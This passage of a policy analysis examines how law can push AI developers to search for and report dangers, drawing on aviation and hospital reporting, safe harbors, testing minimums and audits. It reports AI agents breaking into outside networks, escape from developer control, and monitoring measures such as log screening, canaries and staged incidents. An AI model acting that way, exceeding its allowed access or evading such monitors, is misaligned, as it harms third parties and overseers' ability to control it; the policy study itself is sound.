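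There is little evidence that the Act has made patients safer overall. *Patient Safety Organizations*, a 2019 HHS OIG report, used a survey to find that more than half of hospitals worked with one of these organizations, and that 80% of those hospitals said its feedback had helped prevent harm. But these hospitals had chosen to take part and were describing their impressions. Almost all the hospitals that stayed out said the program duplicated other safety work, so fear of legal consequences wasn't the only obstacle.

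In 2008, when the organizations began operating, 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm, compared with 25% in 2018. Hospitals recorded more of the harm over the same period. But HHS OIG's two studies don't compare hospitals that used the Act's protection with those that didn't, so electronic records or better training could explain the change.

Congress also wanted hospitals to learn from one another through a national database. In 2022 it received 200,110 reports from only three organizations, while one organization told HHS OIG that it alone collects 500,000 a year. The Act removed some of the legal risk of sharing data, but sharing is voluntary and takes work, and the organizations get little useful analysis in return.

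### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, set up a program in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. A year later it gave the job of receiving and analyzing the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses. The FAA explains in Advisory Circular 00-46 that it expected people to report more if another agency protected their identities. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics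 and others.

Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to ask follow-up questions. They then send the strip back, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. Before adding the report to a public database, they remove details that could identify the people or airlines involved. If analysts see an urgent hazard, such as confusing runway markings, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

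The reporter gets two kinds of protection. Federal rules forbid the FAA to use the report itself as evidence for a penalty. The FAA may still learn about a violation in another way, for example from an air traffic controller. It can then record the violation, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the reporter meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
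- The FAA had not found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware or should have become aware of it.

The returned strip is this proof. The last condition also covers what a pilot should have known, so ignoring an obvious mistake doesn't extend the deadline.

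NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached in both cases. A pilot who narrowly avoids a collision can therefore get protection that is unavailable to a pilot who causes one. This encourages reports of near misses, which investigators might not otherwise hear about, without excusing serious harm.

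### What the number of aviation reports can show

The system received around 400 reports a month in its early years and around 100,000 a year by the late 2010s. These numbers alone don't prove that the protection works, though people who want similar protection for AI developers may cite them.

The growth in reports is poor evidence that the penalty waiver encourages reporting, because the waiver's terms have been broadly the same since 1979. Electronic filing made reporting easier, and many airlines now run their own reporting programs, which can forward a crew's report to NASA. Several people may also report the same event. The waiver may explain why pilots reported so much even at the start, but they also had an unusually strong personal interest in safety because they are on board the aircraft.

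The waiver also gives people most reason to report violations that the FAA might discover anyway. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude while a controller is watching gains more protection by filing a report than one whose mistake nobody else noticed. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs. Some administrators in the 2012 hospital study similarly said that an increase in reports could mean either more harm or better reporting.

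In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers who reported incidents and made it an offense not to report them. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the new system started and 980 in its first year. The law almost certainly contributed to such a sudden jump, but these figures don't separate the effect of the protection from that of the new duty to report.

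### When the organization decides whether to look

People who use these systems mostly report events they witnessed, such as a patient's fall or a plane flying too close to a mountain. They can decide whether to report such an event, but they learn of it without having to look for it. By contrast, an AI developer decides as an organization whether to run a capability evaluation at all, and protecting people who report can't produce information that their employer chose not to collect.

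Hospitals sometimes face a decision more like the developer's. Medicare adjusts their payments partly according to how many infections their patients catch, and a hospital usually needs a laboratory test to confirm an infection. HHS OIG's *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* (2017) describes "underculturing", in which a hospital discourages staff from ordering the test for patients with symptoms. The hospital never learns whether there was an infection, so it has nothing to report. It may still give the patient a broad-spectrum antibiotic just in case, which can encourage resistant bacteria.

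Staff at some hospitals had raised this concern with federal health agencies, which warned hospitals about it in 2015 but did not claim that it was common. The case shows how a reporting system can reward not testing, but it does not show how many hospitals have responded this way.

Medicare's audits were badly suited to finding out whether hospitals were avoiding tests for infections. Each year, Medicare chose 400 hospitals at random, asked for their laboratory results, and checked whether they had reported the infections those results revealed. The audits could catch a hospital that hid a positive test, but a hospital that never ordered the test had no result to check. Almost 99% of the hospitals audited for 2016 payments passed.

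The HHS inspector general also recommended looking for suspicious patterns in the data. According to Michigan Public's *Medicare Didn't Investigate Suspicious Reports of Hospital Infections* (2017), the inspector general thought Medicare should have examined 96 hospitals more closely for signs such as improbably low infection rates. This method works because there are thousands of hospitals and the government can predict roughly how many infections each should have. An AI regulator has only a few frontier developers to compare and no reliable estimate of how many dangers a careful developer should find.

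The experience of hospitals and aviation applies more directly to what happens inside an AI developer. Like a nurse who notices a complication, an engineer who reads a strange transcript may not recognize its importance or may assume someone else has reported it. Clear examples of what to report, a quick way to report it and feedback afterwards might have helped OpenAI's staff act on the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. Protection from discipline could also help an engineer who was afraid to speak up.

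## Protecting developers who report what they find

An engineer who reports a dangerous finding mainly needs protection from their employer, the developer. The developer needs protection from more parties, including regulators, prosecutors and anyone whose computers the model has damaged. Lawmakers can protect it from some of them in return for reporting, but they can't restore the weeks lost to a delayed launch or bring back customers who leave.

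### What each protection removes

| Protection | Who can grant it | Whom it works against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit privilege, which keeps internal documents secret | A legislature, and sometimes a court | Anyone who wants the documents, usually private plaintiffs and regulators, less often prosecutors | The facts, the original records and what employees remember |
| Penalty mitigation, which lowers a fine | A legislature, or a regulator for its own fines | That regulator | Private lawsuits, other regulators and, usually, prosecution |
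| Immunity from enforcement | A legislature, or an agency that promises not to act | The agencies covered | Private lawsuits and the agencies of other governments |
| A rule that a report is no admission of fault | A legislature or a regulator | Anyone who treats the report as a confession | Whatever the report helps others find out |

Audit privilege protects developers most against private plaintiffs, who often need the developer's documents to prove their case. If California made developers' test analyses privileged, someone suing under California law couldn't use them, but federal courts apply their own privilege rules to federal claims and might order the developer to hand them over. The state AI laws already exempt summaries of internal-use risk from public-records requests, but a court can still order the developer to produce its own copy.

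Reducing a penalty can save a developer no more than the penalty itself. The EPA waived more than $2 million in penalties for GTE, but a first violation of any of the three state AI laws carries a penalty of at most $1 million. Even a full waiver would hardly matter to a developer that expects to lose tens of millions of dollars from a delayed launch. In those states, a reduction could apply only to violations such as reporting late or breaking a commitment in the developer's own framework. In Europe, where fines can reach hundreds of millions of euros, a reduction could change a developer's decision.

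An agency that promises a developer immunity can rule out only its own enforcement, and its next head may reverse that promise. A state attorney general could still act, and a company whose network the developer's model broke into could still sue unless legislation blocks private lawsuits.

A no-admission rule asks the public to give up the least, but it is also the weakest protection for the developer. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, lets a company report a possible defect while denying that the product has one, so it can report before its engineers agree on the cause. A plaintiff who obtains the report may still use it to find witnesses or to show when the company knew about the problem.

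### What the EU's Code of Practice already offers

Developers who sign the Code of Practice recognize, in the principles that open its safety chapter, that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing." This clause should make it easier to report an incident whose cause is still uncertain. But the victims of an incident haven't signed the Code, and a national court hearing their claim doesn't have to follow it. The clause also doesn't prevent the AI Office from opening an investigation based on what a report contains.

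Developers who sign may also receive lower fines, because the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider commitments in codes of practice when it sets a fine. This resembles penalty mitigation, except that the developer earns it by making commitments rather than by reporting a particular problem. The Act also requires officials not to disclose trade secrets and other confidential information, which reduces the commercial risk of reporting but not the legal risk.

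The Institute for Law & AI has suggested a softer approach for the EU than a full safe harbor. The Commission has discretion over the size of fines, so it could, for instance, publish the discount it would give a developer that found, reported and fixed its own violation. Protecting developers from victims' claims would be a much bigger step and would probably need new legislation.

### What researchers have proposed for AI

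Kolt and colleagues, who raised the worry about testing in 2024, also suggested that if governments make reporting compulsory, they should protect companies from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework". They cited the safe harbors in environmental and financial regulation as possible models.

Those words could cover a little or a lot. Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into a supplier's network. On a narrow reading, the supplier couldn't sue the developer for revealing confidential details in the report. On a broad reading, it couldn't sue over the break-in either. Only the broad reading would remove much of the cost of a dangerous finding, and it would do so at the supplier's expense. (Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would gain from the broad reading, though nothing in the paper suggests that they had it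 in mind.)

The paper pairs this protection with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that regulator-approved auditors could help detect it. Developers would then have a reason to report honestly, but they would not have to look any harder for danger.

Some of the paper's other proposals address harms from reporting that no legislature can remove. To protect developers' reputations, officials could remove a developer's name before passing a report to other developers and outside experts. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers might guess the name from the tests described, and guessing is easy in an industry with so few companies. Developers would tell only the government how they built a model, so competitors couldn't copy it. Only developers that contribute reports would receive them. Unlike legal protection, this would give a company something useful in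 return for sharing its own bad news.

The paper also suggests a kind of bond for voluntary reporting. Each developer would pay a sum on joining and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. However, somebody would have to judge good faith, and a developer that runs weak tests and reports everything it finds would look much like a careful one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors" to protect people who do safety research and auditing in good faith. Lawmakers and developers could both provide them. A developer might, for example, promise not to sue a researcher who breaks its terms of use to test a model. Auditors would qualify only if they followed established best practices, and the protection would have to avoid a "liability gap", presumably meaning harm for which nobody has to pay.

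Protecting outside auditors does little to protect developers that disclose dangers themselves. It is meant to increase the number of auditors. It could still discourage willful ignorance, because a developer gains less from not looking when outsiders can look safely.

Brundage and colleagues would also limit who sees an audit. The company's board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. Any law that gave companies legal protection for completing an audit would need a similar rule, or it would reward them for hiring the auditor least likely to find problems.

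GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbors that encourage candid, early reporting. Most of its six other recommendations would make reporting more demanding. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. They would have to preserve specified data and accept independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. They would also have to make plans to fix failures, and someone would check that they carried them out.

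Combining a wider disclosure duty with a safe harbor makes sense, because the duty increases the number of findings that can harm a developer and the safe harbor reduces the harm from each. A pilot is also sensible because there is little evidence on whether such protections work, and a government can drop a pilot that fails. To learn much from it, regulators would have to protect some kinds of incident and not others, then compare how hard developers searched for each.

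Gold Eagle is a US government program in which AI developers, cybersecurity firms and infrastructure operators share software vulnerabilities so that defenders can fix them. FDD (2026), a policy institute in Washington, predicts that companies will hesitate to share what they know if doing so exposes them to liability or antitrust trouble. That is plausible, but much of this information concerns flaws in other companies' software, which a developer can report at less risk than harm caused by its own model.

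### The American proposal of November 2026

In October 2026 the White House wanted to keep AI safe by threatening developers with lawsuits rather than making new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, though experts doubted that US law covered an AI agent acting on its own. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expected disputes over who would pay.

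Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the Super Intelligence Force took its first "action" after Anthropic's model applied for visas. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The force seemed to change direction when it met at the White House on November 12. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the force had urged government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. The aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, Shorouk News' Arabic account of the Bloomberg story. The official added that agencies' existing standards for taking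 action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

According to CNA, the administration's public statement describes ways to let critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences." It treats incident reporting by AI developers as a separate project, for which officials are writing national standards. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes relief for the companies under attack. The task force encouraged agencies not to act against a company if AI had overwhelmed its defenses.

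In a case like the Hugging Face breach, relief for victims could help Hugging Face if a regulator thought its security had been too weak. It would not help OpenAI, though relief for AI developers might. The remark about outdated standards fits victims better, because precautions that were reasonable a year ago may no longer keep out an AI attacker. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume that the proposal covers damage done by its own models, although the proposal might help the developer if somebody broke into its systems.

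Even on Bloomberg's account, the protection would be limited. The force encouraged agencies to hold back rather than requiring them to, and an agency can't cancel a private lawsuit or stop a state from acting. Twelve months is also short compared with most investigations, and a company that reports in the eleventh month needs to know its protection will outlast the period. A fixed period does give companies a reason to search their old records soon, as EPA's one-time offer to chemical companies did, but talk of an extension weakens that reason.

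On December 3, the force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no liability relief.

When the November meeting raised the prospect of new protection, an older one was due to expire soon. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats, and shields some of their defensive monitoring from wiretapping and surveillance laws. Congress had extended it in September, but only until early December, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

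### How protection can go wrong, and how to draft around it

If reporting a danger spares a developer the consequences, the developer can release a risky model, wait for trouble and then report it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a proposed framework in which a US agency would test models before release but couldn't block them. Developers could go ahead with a release if the agency missed its deadline. The paper argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, would give the framework's other obligations their force. The environmental evidence also supports limited relief, since pollution was higher where states added complete immunity.

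A drafter can waive the fine for developers who report a danger but still require them to compensate victims and remove the danger. Reckless developers would not qualify for the waiver. However, recklessness is easier to prove against a company that wrote its worries down. Unless the law also treats avoiding an obvious test as reckless, this exclusion gives developers another reason to keep nothing in writing.

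Excluding repeated failures from protection has a similar problem. Anthropic searched its old test records and found three break-ins, then looked further and found a fourth. If the fourth counted as a repetition, Anthropic would have lost protection by searching thoroughly. The law could avoid this by treating related incidents as one failure if they all happened before the developer knew about any of them. A developer deserves less sympathy for an incident that happens after it has learned of the problem and promised to fix it.

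Secrecy can also keep evidence from victims. The usual solution is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. EU law takes this approach with cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. A member that confesses can escape the fine, and courts can't order anyone to give its confession to customers who are suing. But courts can order the release of documents that existed before the confession, and the company still owes its customers damages.

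That works for AI only if the victims know they are victims. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, so neither would have known to ask for the logs. A developer should therefore have to tell the people affected, and keep the relevant records, before it gets any protection. This makes reporting more expensive, because it gives each victim information they could use to sue. Whoever drafts the law has to decide who should bear the loss, and there is a good case for protecting the victims, who did nothing to cause it.

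Generous terms may also attract trivial reports. A few of these do little harm when a regulator has only a handful of developers to supervise. The greater risk is that a developer will report a mild result from a weak test so that it can later claim to have been open about the danger. To prevent this, the law can limit protection to what the report describes. If the model turns out to be far more dangerous, and the developer already had reason to think so, the report should give the developer no protection.

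Late discovery is harder to deal with. If the deadline runs from the day of discovery, a company that checks its logs once a year gets the same protection as one that checks every day. Starting the deadline when the company should have known about the incident removes that advantage. But a developer that finds a year-old incident will already have missed the deadline, and may decide to say nothing. A reasonable compromise is to reduce the penalty for a developer that reports a late discovery, so that it pays more than a company that found the incident promptly but less than it would if somebody else exposed it.

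All these conditions can also discourage developers from reporting. Hospitals share less when they doubt their legal protection, and a developer's lawyers will doubt any clause with a long list of exceptions. A regulator could help by deciding quickly, and in writing, whether a report qualifies for protection.

### A model clause

A short clause for a state law could put these replies together as follows.

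1. A developer qualifies for protection if it reports a dangerous finding within 72 hours of learning facts that reasonably support it. It must also contain the danger at once, tell anyone the model has harmed, and fix the cause within 60 days or by a later date that the regulator accepts.
2. The regulator will not fine a qualifying developer for violations that the report discloses. If reasonable monitoring would have revealed the danger more than 30 days earlier, the regulator will waive only half the fine.
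3. The report is not an admission of fault. Nobody may use the report, or any analysis written only for it, as evidence against the developer in a civil case.
4. Logs, test results and other records that exist apart from the report have no protection, and the developer must keep them for five years. Victims can still claim compensation, and the regulator can still restrict the model.
5. The clause does not cover deliberate or reckless violations, anything the developer knew and left out of the report, or a failure with the same cause as one it reported in the past three years. Avoiding an obvious test counts as reckless. Incidents that all happened before the developer learned of the first count as one failure.

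Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to review its riskiest agent logs every week. In early March a software fault stops the reviews, and nobody notices. On March 20 an engineer restarts them and discovers that on March 12 a model working for a customer broke into a parts supplier's network and deleted its orders, costing the supplier $400,000. The developer cuts off the model's internet access and calls the supplier that day. It sends its report to the state on March 22, repairs the review software and keeps the model off the market for two weeks while it builds new safeguards.

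| Consequence | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| Fine of up to $1 million for the missed reviews | Waived |
| Use of the report in the supplier's lawsuit | Barred |
| Use of the agent logs in the lawsuit | Allowed |
| The supplier's loss of $400,000 | The developer pays if the supplier proves its case |
| An order to keep the model offline for longer | Still possible |
| Two weeks of lost sales | The developer bears them |

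Small changes to the facts would change the result. If a manager had switched off the reviews to save money, the violation would be deliberate and the whole fine would apply. If the fault and the break-in had both happened in January, weekly reviews would have revealed the damage more than a month before the engineer did, so the state would waive only half the fine. If the engineer had also seen signs of a second break-in and the developer had left them out of its report, the developer would have no protection for that break-in. And if the same fault stopped the reviews again in June and a violation resulted, the developer would pay the full fine.

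The clause saves this developer up to $1 million and makes the lawsuit somewhat less dangerous, but the lost sales could easily cost it more. If the engineer had never restarted the reviews, the developer would have kept selling the model and owed the supplier nothing unless somebody traced the attack.

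## Requiring a minimum of testing and monitoring

A safe harbor can only reward a developer for restarting its log reviews, while a legal minimum for testing and monitoring can require them. Skipping a required test or review is then a violation in itself, and a regulator can prove it by asking for the result, without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

A minimum requirement doesn't make bad results any less damaging to a developer, so the developer still has a reason to choose a test that finds nothing. As with the EU's testing duty and the approval of new drugs, the rule's effectiveness depends on the tests it requires.

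### What the rule has to settle

The table shows how a developer could satisfy loosely written rules while learning little. The wording is illustrative and doesn't come from any law.

| What the rule must settle | Loose wording | How a developer could comply and learn little | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks | "Significant risks" | Test for offensive language and leave out biology | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, escape from the developer's control, and any risk the regulator adds later |
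| How much elicitation | "Appropriate testing" | Give the model one attempt and no tools | At least the tools, attempts and computing power that the developer uses on benchmarks it publishes |
| Which versions | "The model" | Test an early version, or one that refuses dangerous requests | The version in use or about to go on sale, and a copy that does not refuse |
| When | "Before release" | Use the model inside the company for months first | Before internal use, then at fixed intervals and after major changes |
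| What records | "A summary of results" | Summarize one run out of five | Settings, transcripts and scores for every run, including abandoned ones |
| Who checks | "The developer shall certify" | Approve its own work | A regulator or outside evaluator who can repeat any test |

Elicitation is the hardest of these requirements to specify. Comparing a developer's tests for danger with its other tests of the same model avoids part of the argument over how much elicitation is enough. A developer that wants a high score on a coding benchmark may give its model ten attempts at each problem. If it gives the same model one attempt at each hacking task, it can't easily claim that it didn't know how to do better. This standard also rises as developers find better techniques. However, a technique that helps with coding may not help with biology, and a developer could lower its own standard by publishing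 fewer benchmarks, though it would lose publicity.

There is even less agreement on monitoring. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reviewed the research and drew on three workshops about monitoring AI systems after release. It found gaps, open questions, and repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring.

Requiring developers to read a small sample of transcripts would achieve little, because serious incidents are rare. Someone reading Anthropic's test runs at random would have had to read about 39% of them, or roughly 55,000, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the six break-ins that the company's first search found. A useful rule would require developers to screen every run with software and have people read whatever it flags.

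A regulator could also test whether the screening works instead of arguing about the method. It might slip 100 staged break-ins into a developer's logs and require the monitoring system to flag at least 95, so the developer couldn't pass by monitoring less. The developer might still tune its software to recognize the staged incidents, so the regulator would have to keep changing them.

### Proposed amendments to California's law

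The Institute for Law & AI has proposed changes to SB 53 that would set a minimum for monitoring but not for testing. Developers would have to report escapes and autonomous cyberattacks. They would also have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights and any disruption of critical infrastructure, even if nobody is hurt. The duty would cover all of a developer's foundation models, including those still in training, so a developer could no longer avoid reporting by showing that a model fell below the law's computing threshold.

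The Institute would pair these triggers with a duty to maintain "reasonable incident detection procedures", to discourage willful blindness. A company that reports nothing would then have to be able to show how it had looked for incidents. However, regulators and courts would have to decide much of what counts as "reasonable".

Developers would also have to report near misses and any other incident that they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. The Institute argues that a duty tied to the developer's own belief can be broad without creating legal uncertainty. But a developer can avoid that duty by not forming a belief. An engineer's worried email would be good evidence of what the company thought, which gives its lawyers a reason to discourage such emails.

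The Institute would replace the current summaries of "any assessment" with quarterly risk reports. Large developers would have to cover each type of catastrophic risk and the automation of AI research, including risks from models they use only in-house or offer to selected customers. They would have 24 hours to tell California's Office of Emergency Services if a risk rose substantially above the level in their last report. A developer that had assessed nothing would still have to report on each risk, and might have to admit that it hadn't assessed it.

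A developer could also truthfully write that it had seen no evidence of danger, since the proposal doesn't list any tests. Another of the Institute's amendments partly makes up for this by giving the office powers that come close to a testing requirement, but only after an incident. The office could compel records and testimony, order the developer to investigate specific questions, and bring in outside experts to examine its systems. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

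### Reports by the calendar

A report's due date affects how much a bad result hurts the developer. Arnold and Llerena write that evaluation organizations such as METR prefer regular reports to reports tied to a release, because regular reports save time and don't give companies a reason to rush an assessment before a launch.

A company about to launch a model may have announced a date and may know that a rival is close behind. Another week of testing costs it sales, and a dangerous finding costs it many more. If a report is due on March 31 regardless of the release schedule, the company can find a danger while it still has time to build safeguards. In the worked example, a dangerous finding cost the developer 50. Suppose 20 of that came from postponing an imminent launch. Testing early enough to avoid the postponement would raise the value of a thorough test from −8 to −4. Regular reports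 would therefore reduce the incentive to avoid testing, but the developer would still rather not test.

Regular reports also cover models that a developer never releases. But a developer could finish and release a model between two reporting dates, or delay its hardest tests until the day after a report is due. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose combining periodic assessments with extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and with automated monitoring in between. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a model and the software around it change. They want each conclusion to expire when its assumptions no longer hold.

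Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This would reduce the harm to a company that finds a danger, but a regulator can't enforce a minimum of testing if it can't tell which company ran which test. A law could use anonymous reports to learn about dangers and named reports to check that each company has done its tests.

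### The agencies' practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the document states that it is not legal or compliance guidance.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. For example, an agent finding a way out of its test network would probably be a near miss if the run ended before it left. Neither definition requires anyone to get hurt, so both cover far more events than the state laws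 do.

Several of the practices would be part of a serious search for incidents. Companies should monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. They should plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't, and attack their own monitoring systems to find weaknesses. They should also keep records of actions their controls rejected, which may be the only evidence of a near miss.

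According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", or "super intelligence", is the government's new term for AI), companies should start or resume a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. A leader who has signed such a decision can't later say the risk never came up.

The agencies ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties first, then to share other incidents and near misses voluntarily. A company could therefore follow every detection practice and not share its near misses, or ignore the document altogether.

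The practices could still gain legal force indirectly. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A court might then find a developer with no usable logs careless. If California adopted the Institute's proposal, it could also use the practices to decide which detection procedures are "reasonable".

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company points out two gaps. The agencies' definition of an incident excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden text, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. Their list of things to monitor also omits the accounts and access tokens that agents use to reach other companies' services. In a binding rule, the first gap could let a developer avoid reporting an action by blaming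 an attacker.

According to the same article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized agent behavior between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. The public presumably depended on the companies' own monitoring to learn about the rest.

### Having someone else look

Lawmakers could also assign the search for dangers to people who lose nothing by finding one. How well this works depends on who pays them, who chooses the tests and who controls the results.

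Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has passed new laws on AI auditors. An audit's value depends on what it covers. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, they would have to approve a developer that promised one weak test and ran it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of validating the company's. They also want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, which would show whether a safety test got much less than other work.

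One paper divides audits into four levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. It places the best current practice at the first level and describes the top two as impossible for now. Only at the fourth level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Unless methods improve, audits in 2028 will probably catch missing tests more reliably than deliberately weak ones.

Evaluators embedded in a developer are more likely than visiting auditors to notice a weak test, because they can be present when a manager turns down a stronger one. A visiting auditor may see only the test that the developer ran. But embedded evaluators depend on the developer for access.

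Government testing leaves developers the least choice about testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and couldn't release a model without complying. Some of the tests would be classified, which would make it harder for developers to prepare their models for them. NIST already has a program that tests models on hidden data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

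The current federal scheme for reviewing models before release, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, is voluntary. One proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the scheme has no established criteria for who qualifies as a "trusted partner". The proposal recommends having federally funded research centers assess the testing standards.

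Government evaluators can come under pressure too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the center's independence. An administration that wants its AI industry to succeed may not welcome a test result that delays a major release.

### The evaluator's duty in Anthropic's draft bill

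Anthropic has privately offered members of Congress a draft bill under which independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine each large developer and its models. Evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers would also have to test their own models and report major incidents, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

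This arrangement stops a developer from hiding an evaluator's worst findings, but it allows long delays in reporting them. An evaluator who discovers a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment would have no duty to report it until more than seven weeks later. A developer could lengthen the delay by providing access slowly. Starting the 72 hours when the evaluator first has good evidence of the danger would remove most of this delay.

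The threshold for blocking a model is also high. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. If the evaluator's duty has the same threshold, a finding like the Hugging Face breach might never reach the department through the evaluator.

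Even above the threshold, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Limiting that power would weaken the discovery disincentive, because developers would have less to lose from a dangerous finding, but it would also make a dangerous model harder to stop. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

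Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. That would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but a developer unhappy with a report could still hire someone else the next year. An evaluator with only a handful of possible clients can't afford to lose many. The evaluator therefore has its own discovery disincentive and may test weakly.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give evaluators a reason not to issue clean reports carelessly.

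Control of the results matters as much as payment. Brundage and colleagues write that companies that give outsiders access to private information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A law could let developers keep trade secrets out of public reports while guaranteeing that evaluators can tell the regulator about a dangerous finding without the developer's permission.

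### What the accord's signers have agreed to

The White House accord leaves most of these choices to the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, a team that checks them, and outside review. According to CNA (2026), the timetable that the signers agreed to on December 3, 2026, covers internal monitoring and controls as well as the external auditor and the board committee. By the end of December, the signers will form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a process for introducing controls, including ones that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls.

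The deadline for the auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor hired early could help make the standards stricter, but the company chooses the auditor and, since the standards are internal, can presumably write them too. The accord may lead to more monitoring, especially at companies that did little before. If a company later decides to do less, it would break a public promise but would not break any law.

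### Whether written records lead to action

Most minimum testing standards would require a lot of paperwork. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that this paperwork is useful in itself because it puts pressure on companies to deal with the dangers they record. A company would find it hard to defend ignoring a known danger if the public and the courts could examine its records. They also want courts to be able to compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, which would make unusually thin records look bad. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 had such a rule.

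They argue that companies with no duty to keep records avoid creating them. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as an example of how internal discussion of a risk can contribute to a company's loss in court.

But compulsory records also make it riskier for a company to know about a danger, because a plaintiff knows the records exist and can ask for them by name. Companies may respond by involving lawyers. The National Law Review's advice on the October practices notes that the agencies said nothing about legal privilege, and recommends running incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve whatever protection is available.

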